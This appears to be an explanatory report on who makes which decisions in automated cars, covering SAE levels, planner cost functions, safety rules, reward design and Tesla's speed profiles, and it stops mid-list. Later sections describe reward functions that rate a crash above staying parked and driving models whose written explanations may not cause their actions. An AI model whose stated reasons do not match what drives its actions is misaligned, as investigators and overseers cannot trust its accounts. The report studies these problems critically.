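# Who decides what in an automated car: human goals, the planner's choices, and accountability

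## Which decisions make up a car trip, and who is supposed to make them?

An automated car is a car in which software does some or all of the driving. In a supervised car, the software steers, brakes and accelerates while a person in the driver's seat watches the road and remains the driver. In a driverless car, such as a robotaxi booked through an app, nobody on board drives. Supervised systems are already common. Chinese government data put their penetration rate in passenger cars at 70.5 percent, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. Robotaxis are being introduced by permit. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, plans to let the company Zoox deploy up to 2,500 of them a year for two years, according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles*.

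The driver of an ordinary car decides both where to go and how hard to press the brake, so people seldom need to ask which decision went wrong. When software drives, the decisions are split among several people and companies, some of whom made theirs years before the trip. Fines, compensation and blame depend on who decided what, so assigning them requires a list of the decisions.

### One trip, decision by decision

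A passenger books a robotaxi to the railway station on a wet evening. She has decided to travel, when to leave and where to go. The fleet operator (the company that runs the cars) has already decided to run cars that evening, and in which districts. The operator's software accepts her booking, sends a car and picks a route. On the way, the car's software chooses a speed for the wet road, changes lanes to pass a parked van, and brakes hard when a cyclist swerves. At the station, it has to find a place to stop at the kerb. The passenger may not notice most of the decisions that she didn't make herself.

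The usual way to sort these decisions comes from J. A. Michon's 1985 critical review of models of driver behaviour. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, adopts his three types of driver effort. SAE International is an engineers' association whose vocabulary is used by carmakers and regulators in many countries.

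Strategic effort is trip planning, which includes deciding whether, when and where to go, how to travel and which route to take. Tactical effort is handling the car in traffic, which includes choosing a speed and deciding whether and when to overtake or change lanes. Operational effort consists of split-second reactions, such as making small corrections to keep the car in its lane or braking suddenly when something appears in front of it. The robotaxi passenger's three decisions are strategic, and so is the choice of route. The speed on the wet road and the move around the van are tactical.

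Braking and stopping are harder to classify. SAE International labels acceleration and deceleration operational, but labels the response to an object or event both operational and tactical. That seems right, because slowing for a red light a hundred metres away takes some planning, while braking for a cyclist is closer to a reflex. Deciding where to stop also involves two levels, since choosing the station as the destination is strategic and choosing a gap between two parked taxis outside it is tactical.

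### The dynamic driving task and the SAE levels

Tactical and operational work together make up what SAE International calls the dynamic driving task: everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. The definition lists six subtasks:

- steering;
- accelerating and braking;
- monitoring the surroundings, which means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events and preparing a response;
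- carrying out that response;
- planning manoeuvres;
- making the car conspicuous with lights, horn and signals.

The definition of the dynamic driving task leaves out strategic functions "such as trip scheduling and selection of destinations and waypoints". The same definition is also used in Europe, where FAME's *Dynamic driving task (DDT)* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded taxonomy, repeats it almost word for word under the label "current consensus".

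An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that can together perform the whole dynamic driving task on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking is not sustained, because it acts for just a moment, so a car with only that feature counts as having no driving automation. The SAE levels depend on how much of the task the system takes over, and they are easiest to understand by looking at what the human still has to do.

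| SAE level | What the system does while engaged | What the human still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained, though it may warn or brake in an emergency | All of the driving |
| 1 | Steers, or else controls speed | The other of these two jobs; watch the road; correct the system |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road; correct the system; take over at once when necessary |
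| 3 | Drives, under conditions that its developer has defined | Stay able to take over when the system asks, or when the car plainly malfunctions |
| 4 | Drives under defined conditions, and brings the car to a stable stop by itself if it cannot go on | Nothing |
| 5 | The same, wherever a typically skilled human could reasonably drive | Nothing |

Only Levels 3 to 5 count as an ADS. Levels 1 and 2 are driver support, called supervised systems in this report. The defined conditions (roads, weather, speeds, hours) at Levels 1 to 4 are the operational design domain, or ODD.

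The human's job changes most between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 driver must monitor the driving, while a Level 3 user must only be receptive. SAE International compares being receptive to hearing a telephone ring, which a person can do without monitoring the phone. The Level 3 user may look away from the road, provided that she will notice a takeover request, the system's call for a human to resume driving. At Level 4, the person behind the wheel is a passenger who doesn't have to stay receptive and may sleep.

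An automation level describes a feature rather than a whole car. One car may offer adaptive cruise control at Level 1, automated parking at Level 2 and a motorway feature at Level 4, so the same person can be a passenger while the motorway feature is engaged and a driver before and after. Calling a car "Level 4" is therefore imprecise unless software drives it for the whole of every normal trip, as in most robotaxis.

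SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (September 2026 revision) replaces level names like "partial driving automation" with plain descriptions. Level 2 is now described as driver support for steering and speed that requires continual driver supervision. The taxonomy is still based on the dynamic driving task.

No level on this scale, not even the fifth, includes deciding where to go.

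### Route on one side, speed on the other

SAE International's J3016 classes the choice of route, like the choice of destination, as a strategic decision that belongs to the user, even when navigation software does part of the work. Many people instead picture the car choosing everything after the destination. J3016 treats speed as part of driving, so whoever, or whatever, is driving decides it. A passenger who is late for a train might think of a faster road and a faster pace as two versions of the same request, but only the choice of road is the user's.

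The text is slightly inconsistent about routes. The formal definition of the dynamic driving task excludes destinations and waypoints but does not mention routes, which appear only in the discussion at the end of the document. The examples also differ. A campus shuttle follows a route that its dispatcher has specified. A delivery vehicle keeps to roads that its dispatcher has specified, "but not necessarily routes". In a Level 5 vehicle, the user types in a destination and the vehicle navigates there by itself, as in the common picture. These examples can be reconciled if a route that software works out on the user's behalf still counts as the user's choice. But then "the user decides" means only that the user could have decided, or set the terms.

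SAE International gives the word "user" five meanings: driver, passenger, fallback-ready user, dispatcher and remote assistant, though most readers will take it to mean the person in the car. A passenger, by definition, has no role in operating the vehicle. For ride-hailing and delivery fleets, J3016 allows that software may choose the timing, route and even destination, in line with purposes defined by the user, who in this case is the dispatcher or the company doing the dispatching. Its list of fleet operations includes authorising each trip, with payment and route selection as examples.

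So a human or a company still makes the strategic decisions in a robotaxi, as the scheme requires, but the fleet operator makes many of them. For example, a passenger chooses to go to the station, but if the operator then sends the empty car across town because it expects customers there, the operator has chosen the destination of that second trip.

### Two words to avoid, and what a level means

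SAE International rejects "autonomous", the everyday word for these cars, for several reasons. Roboticists first used it for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. It later came to mean "automated", which obscures whether a car depends on outside communication for important functions. A car that does would be better described as cooperative. Usage is also inconsistent. Some people reserve the word for Level 5, others apply it to every level, and some US state laws have applied it from about Level 3 up. In law, autonomy means self-government, and no automated driving system governs itself. These systems run on algorithms and, in SAE International's phrase, "obey the commands of users".

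The last argument is right that the software does not govern itself, but it somewhat overstates how far the software obeys its users. J3016 itself lets a Level 4 system delay a user's request to take over, for instance in a tight curve, and an ADS cannot obey both a passenger and a dispatcher when they want different things. Still, the software did not set its own goals, so each of its choices traces back to the people who set those goals and the people who wrote the algorithms.

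The word "control" causes a different problem. Engineers use it for feedback loops, while lawyers use phrases such as "actual physical control" that have little to do with such loops. Saying that a driver "does not have control" may suggest that she has lost all authority over the car, when she has only stopped steering. SAE International prefers "operate" and "perform the dynamic driving task". For those who insist on "control", it borrows advice from the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith that they should first describe the control system they mean, including which of its goals, inputs, processes and outputs a human designer fixed, and what authority human or computer agents have over the rest. This is a good standard for a crash investigation, but it is demanding for a newspaper story.

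People also tend to read too much into a feature's level. SAE International holds that no test or set of tests could conclusively establish a level, so the manufacturer assigns one based on what it designed the feature to do and what it expects of the human. Actual performance does not change the level or the human's assigned role. For example, a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the fallback-ready user. A Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 with a test driver at the wheel, and a Level 5 system does not drop to Level 4 when it meets a road it cannot handle.

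The level therefore describes who is supposed to decide, and the manufacturer, an interested party, chooses it. If a manufacturer designs a feature as Level 2, the driver is supposed to supervise it, however rarely the software needs correcting. J3016 also describes its roles as technical rather than legal, and the 2026 revision adds that the document "is not a safety standard". A court may start from the level, but nothing in the document requires the court to rely on the level alone.

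### The actors

J3016 identifies three primary actors: the human user, the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle. Questions of accountability require splitting the human user into more than one actor and adding two actors outside the vehicle.

The driver performs some or all of the dynamic driving task in real time, and in a supervised car she also decides when to switch the system on and off. The passenger does none of it. The fallback-ready user exists only at Level 3. She is not driving, but she must be qualified and able to drive, and she becomes the driver again when she responds to a takeover request.

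Driverless service involves people the passenger will probably never meet. The fleet operator checks that cars are fit for the road, engages their driving systems, authorises trips, maintains the vehicles and deals with the police and emergency services on the cars' behalf. The remote assistant, who may work for the operator, gives information or advice to a car in a situation it cannot handle, while the car's own system keeps driving. Remote assistance is becoming an occupation with its own training. In August 2026, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body, published a voluntary baseline for how companies should train, qualify and assess remote assistants (AVSC, 2026).

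The developer, the company that builds the driving system, affects every trip through choices it made earlier. It decides the system's level of automation, the conditions in which the system will work and what counts as proper use. It also writes the software that weighs delay against risk when the car picks a manoeuvre. SAE International mentions manufacturers in this role but doesn't count them among the primary actors. That is reasonable in a taxonomy of driving, but it would be an odd omission in an account of responsibility.

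Public authorities decide which systems may use the road and what they must be able to do there. China's new mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 systems takes effect on July 1, 2027. According to Global Times, it requires them to perform at least as safely as a competent and attentive human driver. Eighteen vehicle manufacturers were among its main drafters, so developers also contributed to the authority's decision. Authorities can also intervene during a trip. A police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that traffic should ignore a stop sign changes the conditions to which the ADS must respond, but she does not become a remote driver under J3016.

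### Handing over a goal, handing over an action

When the passenger types "station", she delegates a different kind of task from a driver who tells her car to park itself in a particular space. In *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998) classify delegation between agents, human or artificial, partly by how the task is specified. Delegation is open when the delegating party names a goal and leaves the means to the other party, and closed when she specifies the action itself. The parking request is near the closed end and the robotaxi booking near the open one. Most requests fall somewhere in between. For example, a driver who activates an overtaking feature has chosen the manoeuvre but not when to start it or which gap to use.

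The passenger has good reason to leave her instructions open. *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor* explains that a client who wants to benefit from the other party's local knowledge and adaptation cannot specify everything in advance. The passenger, for example, does not know about the parked van. The paper also observes that a helpful agent must often go beyond the literal request, and that conflicts begin there because the agent may judge the client's interests differently from the client. A robotaxi that drops her off around the corner because the station forecourt is full has arguably served her well, unless she has a heavy suitcase and four minutes to catch the train.

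Castelfranchi and Falcone also consider whether the party who receives a task may pass it on. This is routine in a robotaxi, with each party leaving some decisions to the next. The passenger delegates the trip to the fleet operator, and the operator delegates the driving to software whose developer decided long before how it would choose.

The table lists the main decisions and who is supposed to make each one. It assumes that the supervised car has a Level 2 system, the Level 3 car has a motorway feature and the robotaxi is Level 4. The entries mostly follow the roles in J3016, but those for the robotaxi's route and stopping place describe a typical service, and companies may arrange these differently.

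| Decision | Supervised car (Level 2) | Level 3 car, system engaged | Robotaxi (Level 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether and when to travel | Driver | The same person, now the fallback-ready user | Passenger, if the fleet operator has a car in service and accepts the trip |
| Destination | Driver | Fallback-ready user | Passenger, within the area served; fleet operator when the car is empty |
| Route | Driver, often on the advice of navigation software | Fallback-ready user, likewise | Fleet operator, through its software |
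| Whether to engage the system | Driver | Driver, before engagement; the ADS refuses outside its ODD | Fleet operator; the ADS refuses outside its ODD |
| Speed | Driver, who supervises the speed the system holds | ADS | ADS |
| Lane changes and overtaking | Driver, even where the system carries them out | ADS, where the feature includes them | ADS |
| Split-second steering and braking | System, with the driver correcting it | ADS | ADS |
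| What to do when the system cannot go on | Driver, at once | Fallback-ready user, after a takeover request | ADS; a remote assistant may advise it on how to continue |
| Exact stopping place | Driver | Driver, after leaving the motorway | ADS, near the point the passenger asked for |
| Conditions in which the system may drive | Developer, within the authority's rules | Developer, within the authority's rules | Developer and fleet operator, within the authority's rules |

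## How does a planner get from a destination to a manoeuvre?

The robotaxi passenger has asked to go to the station. The planner, the part of the software that chooses the route, speed and path, has to turn that request into steering and braking, and keep doing so as the traffic changes. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) splits the work of an automated car into sensing, planning and acting. Planning starts from a picture of the surroundings and ends with a path for the car to follow. In the traditional design it runs in stages, from the whole trip down to the next few seconds, and people have decided something in advance at every stage.

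### From the map to the brakes

The planner first finds a route. It stores the road network as a graph, in which junctions are points and the stretches of road between them are edges. Each edge has a weight, usually the expected travel time, and a search algorithm finds the chain of edges with the lowest total weight. The classic algorithm, which Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959, works outward from the start. It keeps a list of places it has reached but not yet searched from, with the lowest total found so far for each, and always continues from the place with the lowest total. Once that place is the destination, no other route can have a lower total.

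Suppose the station is 12 minutes away by the ring road and 11 minutes away through the centre, so the search returns the central route. The fleet operator then adds two minutes for every turn across oncoming traffic. If the central route has one such turn and the ring road has none, the central route now counts as 13 minutes and the search returns the ring road. An operator can also delete the roads on which its cars may not drive, and then no search will return them, however short they are. People have therefore decided which roads the graph contains, what the weights measure and what counts as a drawback.

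When the car comes up behind a slow bus, the planner must choose a behaviour that the route does not specify, such as following, yielding or overtaking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compare this to a driving instructor saying "overtake that car on your left" rather than giving a distance in metres and a rate of acceleration. Limiting the planner to a short list of behaviours also reduces computation. By their account, it keeps the number of paths to inspect at any moment below about 10,000, however far ahead the planner plans.

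Developers decide which manoeuvres a planner can choose from. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a driving model whose training data use a fixed list of fifteen decisions, seven about speed and eight about position on the road. One is to cross a lane line briefly to get round a blockage. A planner without that option could leave the car stuck behind a broken-down van until someone towed the van away.

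Next, the planner generates candidate paths for the behaviour, each with its own speeds and clearances, and scores them with a cost function, a formula that adds up risk, delay, rule-breaking and discomfort. The planner takes the path with the lowest total. Developers choose what goes into the formula and how much each item counts.

Motion control then turns the chosen path into commands to the steering, motor and brakes, and corrects any drift from the path. In NVIDIA's model, for example, a path is 64 points a tenth of a second apart, and in simulator tests a separate controller steers the car along them. A controller decides little beyond how to follow the path, within limits engineers have set on how sharply it may turn or brake.

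### One cyclist, three paths

An invented example shows how much depends on the scoring. A car comes up behind a cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. It can wait behind her, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the line and leave her plenty of room. The developer has written this cost function:

cost = seconds of delay + 1,000,000 × probability of injury + 15 if the car crosses the line

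| Path | Delay | Probability of injury | Line penalty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 20 s | 0.000001 | 0 | 20 + 1 = 21 |
| Squeeze past | 2 s | 0.00004 | 0 | 2 + 40 = 42 |
| Cross the line | 3 s | 0.000002 | 15 | 3 + 2 + 15 = 20 |

The car crosses the line because that option has the lowest cost, by one point. If the developer had set the line penalty at 20, crossing would cost 25 and the car would wait. With the original penalty but an injury weight of 100,000, the car would squeeze past, at a cost of 6 against 18.2 for crossing and 20.1 for waiting. With an injury weight above 2,000,000, it would wait, because crossing is slightly riskier than waiting.

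The destination was the same in every case, and so were the road and the cyclist. The developer's weights decided the manoeuvre.

The formula counts everything in seconds, so each weight can be read as an amount of delay. Crossing the line counts as much as fifteen seconds of delay. An injury that is certain to happen counts as much as a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. With the lower weight, it counts as much as 28 hours. Few developers would want to defend either figure in public, but any formula that adds delay to risk must set some rate between them. The formula also combines effects on different people, since the passenger gains the time and the cyclist bears most of the risk. Letting the passenger select a driving profile, such as "hurried", could change the weights, but only to values the developer has defined.

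The probabilities matter as much as the weights. The software, not a person, estimates the 0.00004 from what the sensors detect and a prediction of what the cyclist will do. When two paths score 20 and 21, a small error in that estimate can change which one the planner chooses.

### What experts would have the car do

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked experts on automated vehicles about nearly the same situation. They approached 35 experts and interviewed 18, twelve from universities and six from industry. The paper's participant list covers four countries, with seven people from the Netherlands, six from the US, four from the UK and one from Israel, although its text gives the number of countries as seven.

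The researchers first asked the experts general questions about what an automated vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre. They then showed a video in which a car taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing, no safe passing zone is in sight, and the opposite lane is empty. The experts had to predict what would happen next and explain why.

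Suryana and colleagues looked for human reasons because of the theory of meaningful human control. Its tracking condition requires an automated system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the people concerned. They sorted the answers to the general questions into four levels of decision and thirteen categories of reason, such as regulatory compliance, fairness and comfort. The table gives the main reasons at each level.

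| Level | Reasons the experts gave |
|---|---|
| Moral | Obeying traffic law as a duty; treating road users equally and protecting vulnerable ones; cutting emissions; refusing to copy unsafe local habits |
| Strategic | Balancing safety against trip time; respecting a passenger's wish to arrive sooner; limiting speed in pedestrian zones; planning for sensor failure |
| Tactical | Overtaking and merging safely; leaving extra room where visibility is poor; driving courteously and predictably; avoiding both harsh braking and excessive caution |
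| Operational | Watching the surroundings continuously; giving clear and timely takeover warnings; not relying on a driver to stay alert; logging red-light violations |

The lower three levels have the same names as in J3016, but their boundaries differ. Limiting speed in pedestrian zones is strategic here, whereas choosing a speed is tactical in J3016.

Only one expert, the only specialist in law, said that the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several others thought it should cross the lines. They argued that a car close behind may frighten the cyclist, that a slow queue creates its own risks, and that passengers lose patience. Some predicted that the software would obey the lines and that a human driver would then take control and overtake anyway. One expected overtaking to be legal, saying that UK drivers may pass a cyclist who is travelling below 10 miles per hour.

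One expert would keep the car behind the cyclist to avoid a risky manoeuvre, while another would have it overtake because holding up traffic is also risky. Both appealed to safety, so a developer told to put safety first still has to decide which risks to count.

Suryana and colleagues propose that safety should always come first, that obeying the law should be the default, and that a car may break a traffic rule for good practical reasons if safety is fully maintained. Their evidence for the last point is weak. The questions about the video asked for predictions, so only the experts who volunteered an opinion said what the car *should* do, and the sample included no regulators. The priority for safety had much wider support, but it fits badly with the cyclist formula, in which a large enough time saving can always justify a little more risk.

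### Hard limits

One way to prevent that trade is to place a limit outside the cost function, so that the planner must reject any path that breaks the limit, however well the path scores otherwise. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, is a set of such limits. They wanted engineers to be able to prove that a car follows the rules, because they considered it impractical to prove safety by driving enough miles. They calculate that a car would have to drive about 30 billion miles to demonstrate a rate of one fatality per billion hours, and would have to start again after any change to its planning code.

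RSS puts five common-sense rules into mathematical form:

- do not hit someone from behind;
- do not cut in recklessly;
- do not take the right of way when others have not given it;
- be careful where visibility is limited;
- avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

The rule about hitting someone from behind leads to a formula for the smallest safe gap. It assumes that the car in front brakes hard, that the car behind may still be speeding up during its response time, and that it then brakes only moderately:

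d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / (2b) − w² / (2B)

Here v is the rear car's speed, w is the front car's speed, t is the rear car's response time, and a is its greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

In this example, two cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is half a second, and a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. These values are illustrative and are not from any standard. The safe gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, the gap falls to 22 metres.

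When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must respond within time t and then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car in front, provided the front car never brakes harder than B and never reverses.

The proof therefore depends on B, which is an assumption about other people's driving and brakes. A higher value covers more cases but makes the car drive more cautiously. If B were infinite, the car would treat everything ahead as stationary and would need a gap of 65 metres in this example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulation should set such values, because they determine what any driver may assume about everyone else. That seems right, since the choice between 22 and 40 metres affects every other road user.

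For a car about to cross the centre line, oncoming traffic matters more. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, also covers two cars approaching each other in one lane. They share responsibility for avoiding a collision, so the safe distance has to allow for both to respond and stop. With the same illustrative inputs, that distance is about 131 metres. A planner bound by RSS could not save time by steering into the path of an oncoming car closer than that, however heavily its cost function penalised delay.

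### Ranked rules

RSS does not settle whether the car should cross a solid line when the road is clear. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) handle such conflicts by ranking rules instead of weighting them. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv, and used rulebooks on its cars. The paper's examples are simplified and do not reproduce the company's specification.

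Each rule in a rulebook measures how badly an outcome breaks it. A speed-limit rule, for instance, might count the seconds spent above the limit. The rulebook also ranks the rules by priority. If every rule is ranked against every other, the planner compares two paths by the highest-priority rule on which they differ and chooses the path that breaks it less, regardless of lower-priority rules. In one example, a car cannot stop in time for an obstacle and can avoid it only by crossing a double solid line. The car crosses because the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing.

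In a case similar to the cyclist example, an obstacle partly blocks the car's path. The car can pass close to it within its lane, or leave more room by crossing the lane boundary. The order of two rules determines the manoeuvre, as the weights did in the formula. The car stays in its lane if lane-keeping ranks above clearance, and crosses the boundary if clearance ranks higher.

Strict ranking lets even a tiny difference on the top rule override every rule below it. Suppose the developer of the invented car puts "minimise the probability of injury" at the top. The car will then wait, because waiting is safer than crossing by one chance in a million, and it would wait an hour for the same reason. The developer can avoid this by applying the rule only when the probability exceeds a threshold of, say, five in a million. Squeezing past still breaks the rule, but waiting and crossing now tie.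 The car then waits if the next rule is to stay on its side of the line, or crosses if the next rule is to avoid delay.

A rulebook still depends on human choices, but these are thresholds and an order of priority, which outsiders can read and dispute more easily than a set of weights. Censi and colleagues would ideally leave the priorities to national regulation based on public debate, and let developers decide whatever the regulation leaves open.

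Some of those priorities would need the debate. In another of the paper's examples, the car must either hit an object in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. The rulebook ranks avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car hits the object. Most people would probably accept that result, but the same ranking would make the car choose a severe collision that was someone else's fault over a mild one that was its own.

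### Planners that learn

On the road, many newer planners use a neural network to turn camera images into a path, rather than a cost function written by a developer. The network's internal numbers are also called weights, but training sets them, and nobody chooses them one by one.

The simplest training method is imitation, in which the network learns to predict what a human driver did next in a recorded situation. How much risk it accepts to avoid delay then depends on how much the recorded drivers accepted, and nobody can find that amount by inspecting the network. People still choose whose driving to record and which recordings to discard. NVIDIA's data for Alpamayo-R1 consisted of 80,000 hours of driving from more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries. Human labellers had to remove illegal or unsafe driving from a smaller set of clips, each with a written reason for the manoeuvre. A labeller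 who counted every crossing of a solid line as illegal would remove clips of drivers who crossed it to give a cyclist room and keep clips of those who waited.

Such a network does not have to choose the route itself. NVIDIA tested versions of the model with and without the route as an input. In the smallest version, the average distance between the human driver's path and the best of six predicted paths was 0.96 metres without the route and 0.79 metres with it.

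With reinforcement learning, engineers again write explicit weights. The network tries different ways of driving, usually in simulation, a reward function scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward function is in effect a cost function with the sign reversed, used during training instead of on the road. After imitation training, NVIDIA scored Alpamayo-R1's paths on distance from the human's path, collisions and jerkiness, with a weight for each. That part of the reward has no separate term for delay or traffic law, so the model has to learn about both mainly from the recorded drivers.

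A developer can also leave the weights adjustable. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) follow an earlier system called Gigaflow and train simulated drivers with randomly drawn penalties, most of which the network receives as inputs. The reward for reaching a waypoint is always 0.25, while the penalty for running a red light ranges from 0 to 1. For about a quarter of these drivers, the penalty is smaller than the reward. This is deliberate, because the training needs a varied population. But a company that put such a network in a real car would have to choose the settings, just as the developer had to with the cyclist formula.

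### The price of a crash

Researchers have often set these numbers badly. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely. One check compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Anyone would prefer the parked car, but of the nine reward functions for which the team could work out both scores, seven gave the crash the higher score.

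A stricter check is to calculate how often a car could crash before the reward function rated staying parked above driving. Of the nine reward functions, even the one with the lowest limit still rated driving higher for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard, but that standard does apply to the other eight.

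The eight research teams that explained how they designed their rewards all set the numbers by trial and error, adjusting them until the simulated car drove acceptably. This method can miss a badly chosen number, because a car may drive acceptably in the simulator for reasons that don't carry over to other roads. These were research publications, so they don't show what companies use in their products.

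A planner that faces heavy penalties for crashes early in training may learn not to move at all. In experiments reported in *DriveMind* (2025), a reward function that penalised collisions and rewarded nothing produced cars that drove at close to zero speed. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

Their criticism has not ended the problem. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found too little attention to reward design, and made the same criticism of the cost functions in conventional planners. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists many terms in use, including penalties for jerkiness and speed, rewards for keeping a time gap, and bonuses for each moment without a collision, and someone has to decide how much weight each term gets.

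*CaRL* (2025) offers a simpler design. At each step, the car's reward is the share of the route it has just completed, multiplied by factors between 0 and 1 that lower it for lesser faults such as speeding. A collision carries a separate, hard penalty, so the car may speed to avoid a crash. This reward is much easier to check than a long list of terms, but it doesn't pass the parked-car test automatically. A car that crashes halfway may already have earned half the reward for the route, so the parked car scores higher only if the collision penalty exceeds that amount.

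Recent reward values can still look strange. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) awards 25 points for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On those figures alone, driving scores higher than staying parked as long as fewer than 62.5 percent of trips end with the car hitting a pedestrian. Safe reinforcement learning usually limits risk by separate means as well, so the trained car may not drive that way. Still, setting a larger penalty for hitting a pedestrian than for hitting a vehicle does not make the size of either penalty sensible.

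### What can still be inspected

If a planner scores candidate paths, an investigator can list them, read their scores and rerun the choice with a different weight. A network that turns images into a path produces no such list. Vision-language-action models, which produce text as well as a path, seem to offer a substitute. Alpamayo-R1, for example, writes a short explanation before it generates a path, such as that the car is stopping because of a stop sign and other vehicles in the intersection.

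One reason not to take these explanations at face value is where the training examples come from. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) extracts a manoeuvre from a driving log and then uses other models to select the reason that best fits it. NVIDIA's automatic labelling model is also shown what the car did next when it identifies the decision. Nobody asks the driver in either case, so the network learns to write plausible explanations of manoeuvres, which may not be the drivers' own reasons.

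*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how a component of NVIDIA's Alpamayo generates the car's path from the images, the car's recent motion, the prompt and the written reasoning together. The component can use the reasoning but does not have to. NVIDIA acknowledged that imitation training alone could produce text and paths that contradict each other, so it added a reward for paths that match the manoeuvre described, and consistency improved by 37 percent. But this reward measures agreement, so a text that merely fitted a path chosen on other grounds would earn it too.

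*CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested whether the explanation influences the path by giving models contradictory explanations for the same scene, calling for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration. The paths stayed nearly identical as long as the model had either the camera images or the car's recent motion. In Alpamayo-1.5, a later model in the same family, the text had no measurable influence in any configuration. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, also warns that a text may explain an action after the fact without having determined it.

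This is compatible with NVIDIA's finding that training on written reasons helped. On difficult scenes, the model trained with them had an average error of 0.87 metres, against 0.99 for one trained on paths alone. Learning to explain manoeuvres may improve a network even if the explanations have no effect while the car is driving. But an investigator who reads "slowing for the cyclist" in a crash log should not assume that the car slowed because of the cyclist.

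Researchers can get better evidence by changing the scene. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a test in which researchers remove the object singled out in the explanation from the image and see whether the path changes. Investigators can also examine the developers' labelling instructions, reward terms and rules for discarding data. Because RSS applies to a car's motion regardless of how the software produced it, they can check a learned planner's path against the same safe distances as any other planner's. With the illustrative values above, that check would catch a car that pulled out to pass a cyclist with oncoming traffic 100 metres away, but it would not explain why the car had pulled out.

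## Who decides how fast the car goes?

Under J3016, the driver of a supervised car decides its speed, even while the software works the accelerator. But the software may pick a speed she would not have picked, and some cars don't let her specify the one she wants. People argue about this more than about lane changes, partly because speed is easier to check. A police officer with a radar gun can compare a car's speed with the posted limit, but there is no similar numerical standard for a good lane change.

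### Four ways to divide the decision

With ordinary cruise control, the driver sets a speed and the car holds it. Some systems let the driver set a margin instead, such as 10 percent above the speed limit. Others offer preset driving profiles, such as cautious or hurried, and the developer decides which speeds go with each. In a driverless car, the developer can decide the speed without asking anyone on board.

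The differences show when the limit changes. The table supposes that a car leaves a 50 km/h road for a 30 km/h zone.

| What the human sets | What the developer settles | What happens at the 30 km/h sign |
|---|---|---|
| A number, say 50 km/h | How gently the car reaches and holds it | The car continues at 50 until the driver changes the number |
| A margin, say 10 percent | How the car identifies the limit, and the largest margin on offer | The car's top speed falls from 55 to 33, if it has read the sign correctly |
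| A profile, say "hurried" | Which speeds the profile allows | The car slows by an amount that the driver can learn only from experience |
| Nothing | Everything, within the law | The car slows as the developer intended, or fails to |

A margin depends on the software reading the signs correctly. Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* mentions tests in Belgium and Denmark in which Tesla's cars had trouble reading speed limits and keeping to them. A profile leaves more to the developer because the driver doesn't choose a speed.

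### Tesla's path from a margin to a profile

Tesla has tried several of these arrangements in one product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Despite its name, FSD is a Level 2 system, so its user remains the driver.

An early test version had three profiles called Chill, Average and Assertive. According to InsideEVs, Average and Assertive allowed illegal rolling stops, in which the car creeps past a stop sign without halting. A driver who picked Average because it sounded normal had therefore also agreed to let the car break the law at some junctions.

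Later versions kept profiles but let the driver set the maximum speed separately. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the owner's manual from before version 14, describes three driving styles (Chill, Standard and Hurry) and a "Max Speed Offset", the percentage by which the car could exceed the speed limit it had detected. A driver could, for example, choose Chill and still set a high offset.

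Tesla merged the two choices in October 2025. According to its release notes for FSD version 14.1, which Electrek (2025) reproduced on October 7, the software now determines the speed from the driver's profile, the speed limit and the surrounding traffic. The scroll wheel on the steering wheel, which used to adjust the offset, now changes the profile. Tessie, a site that tracks Tesla's updates, has the same wording in its entry for the software release, *Version 2025.32.8.5*.

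There are now five profiles, and Tesla defines them loosely in the current manual:

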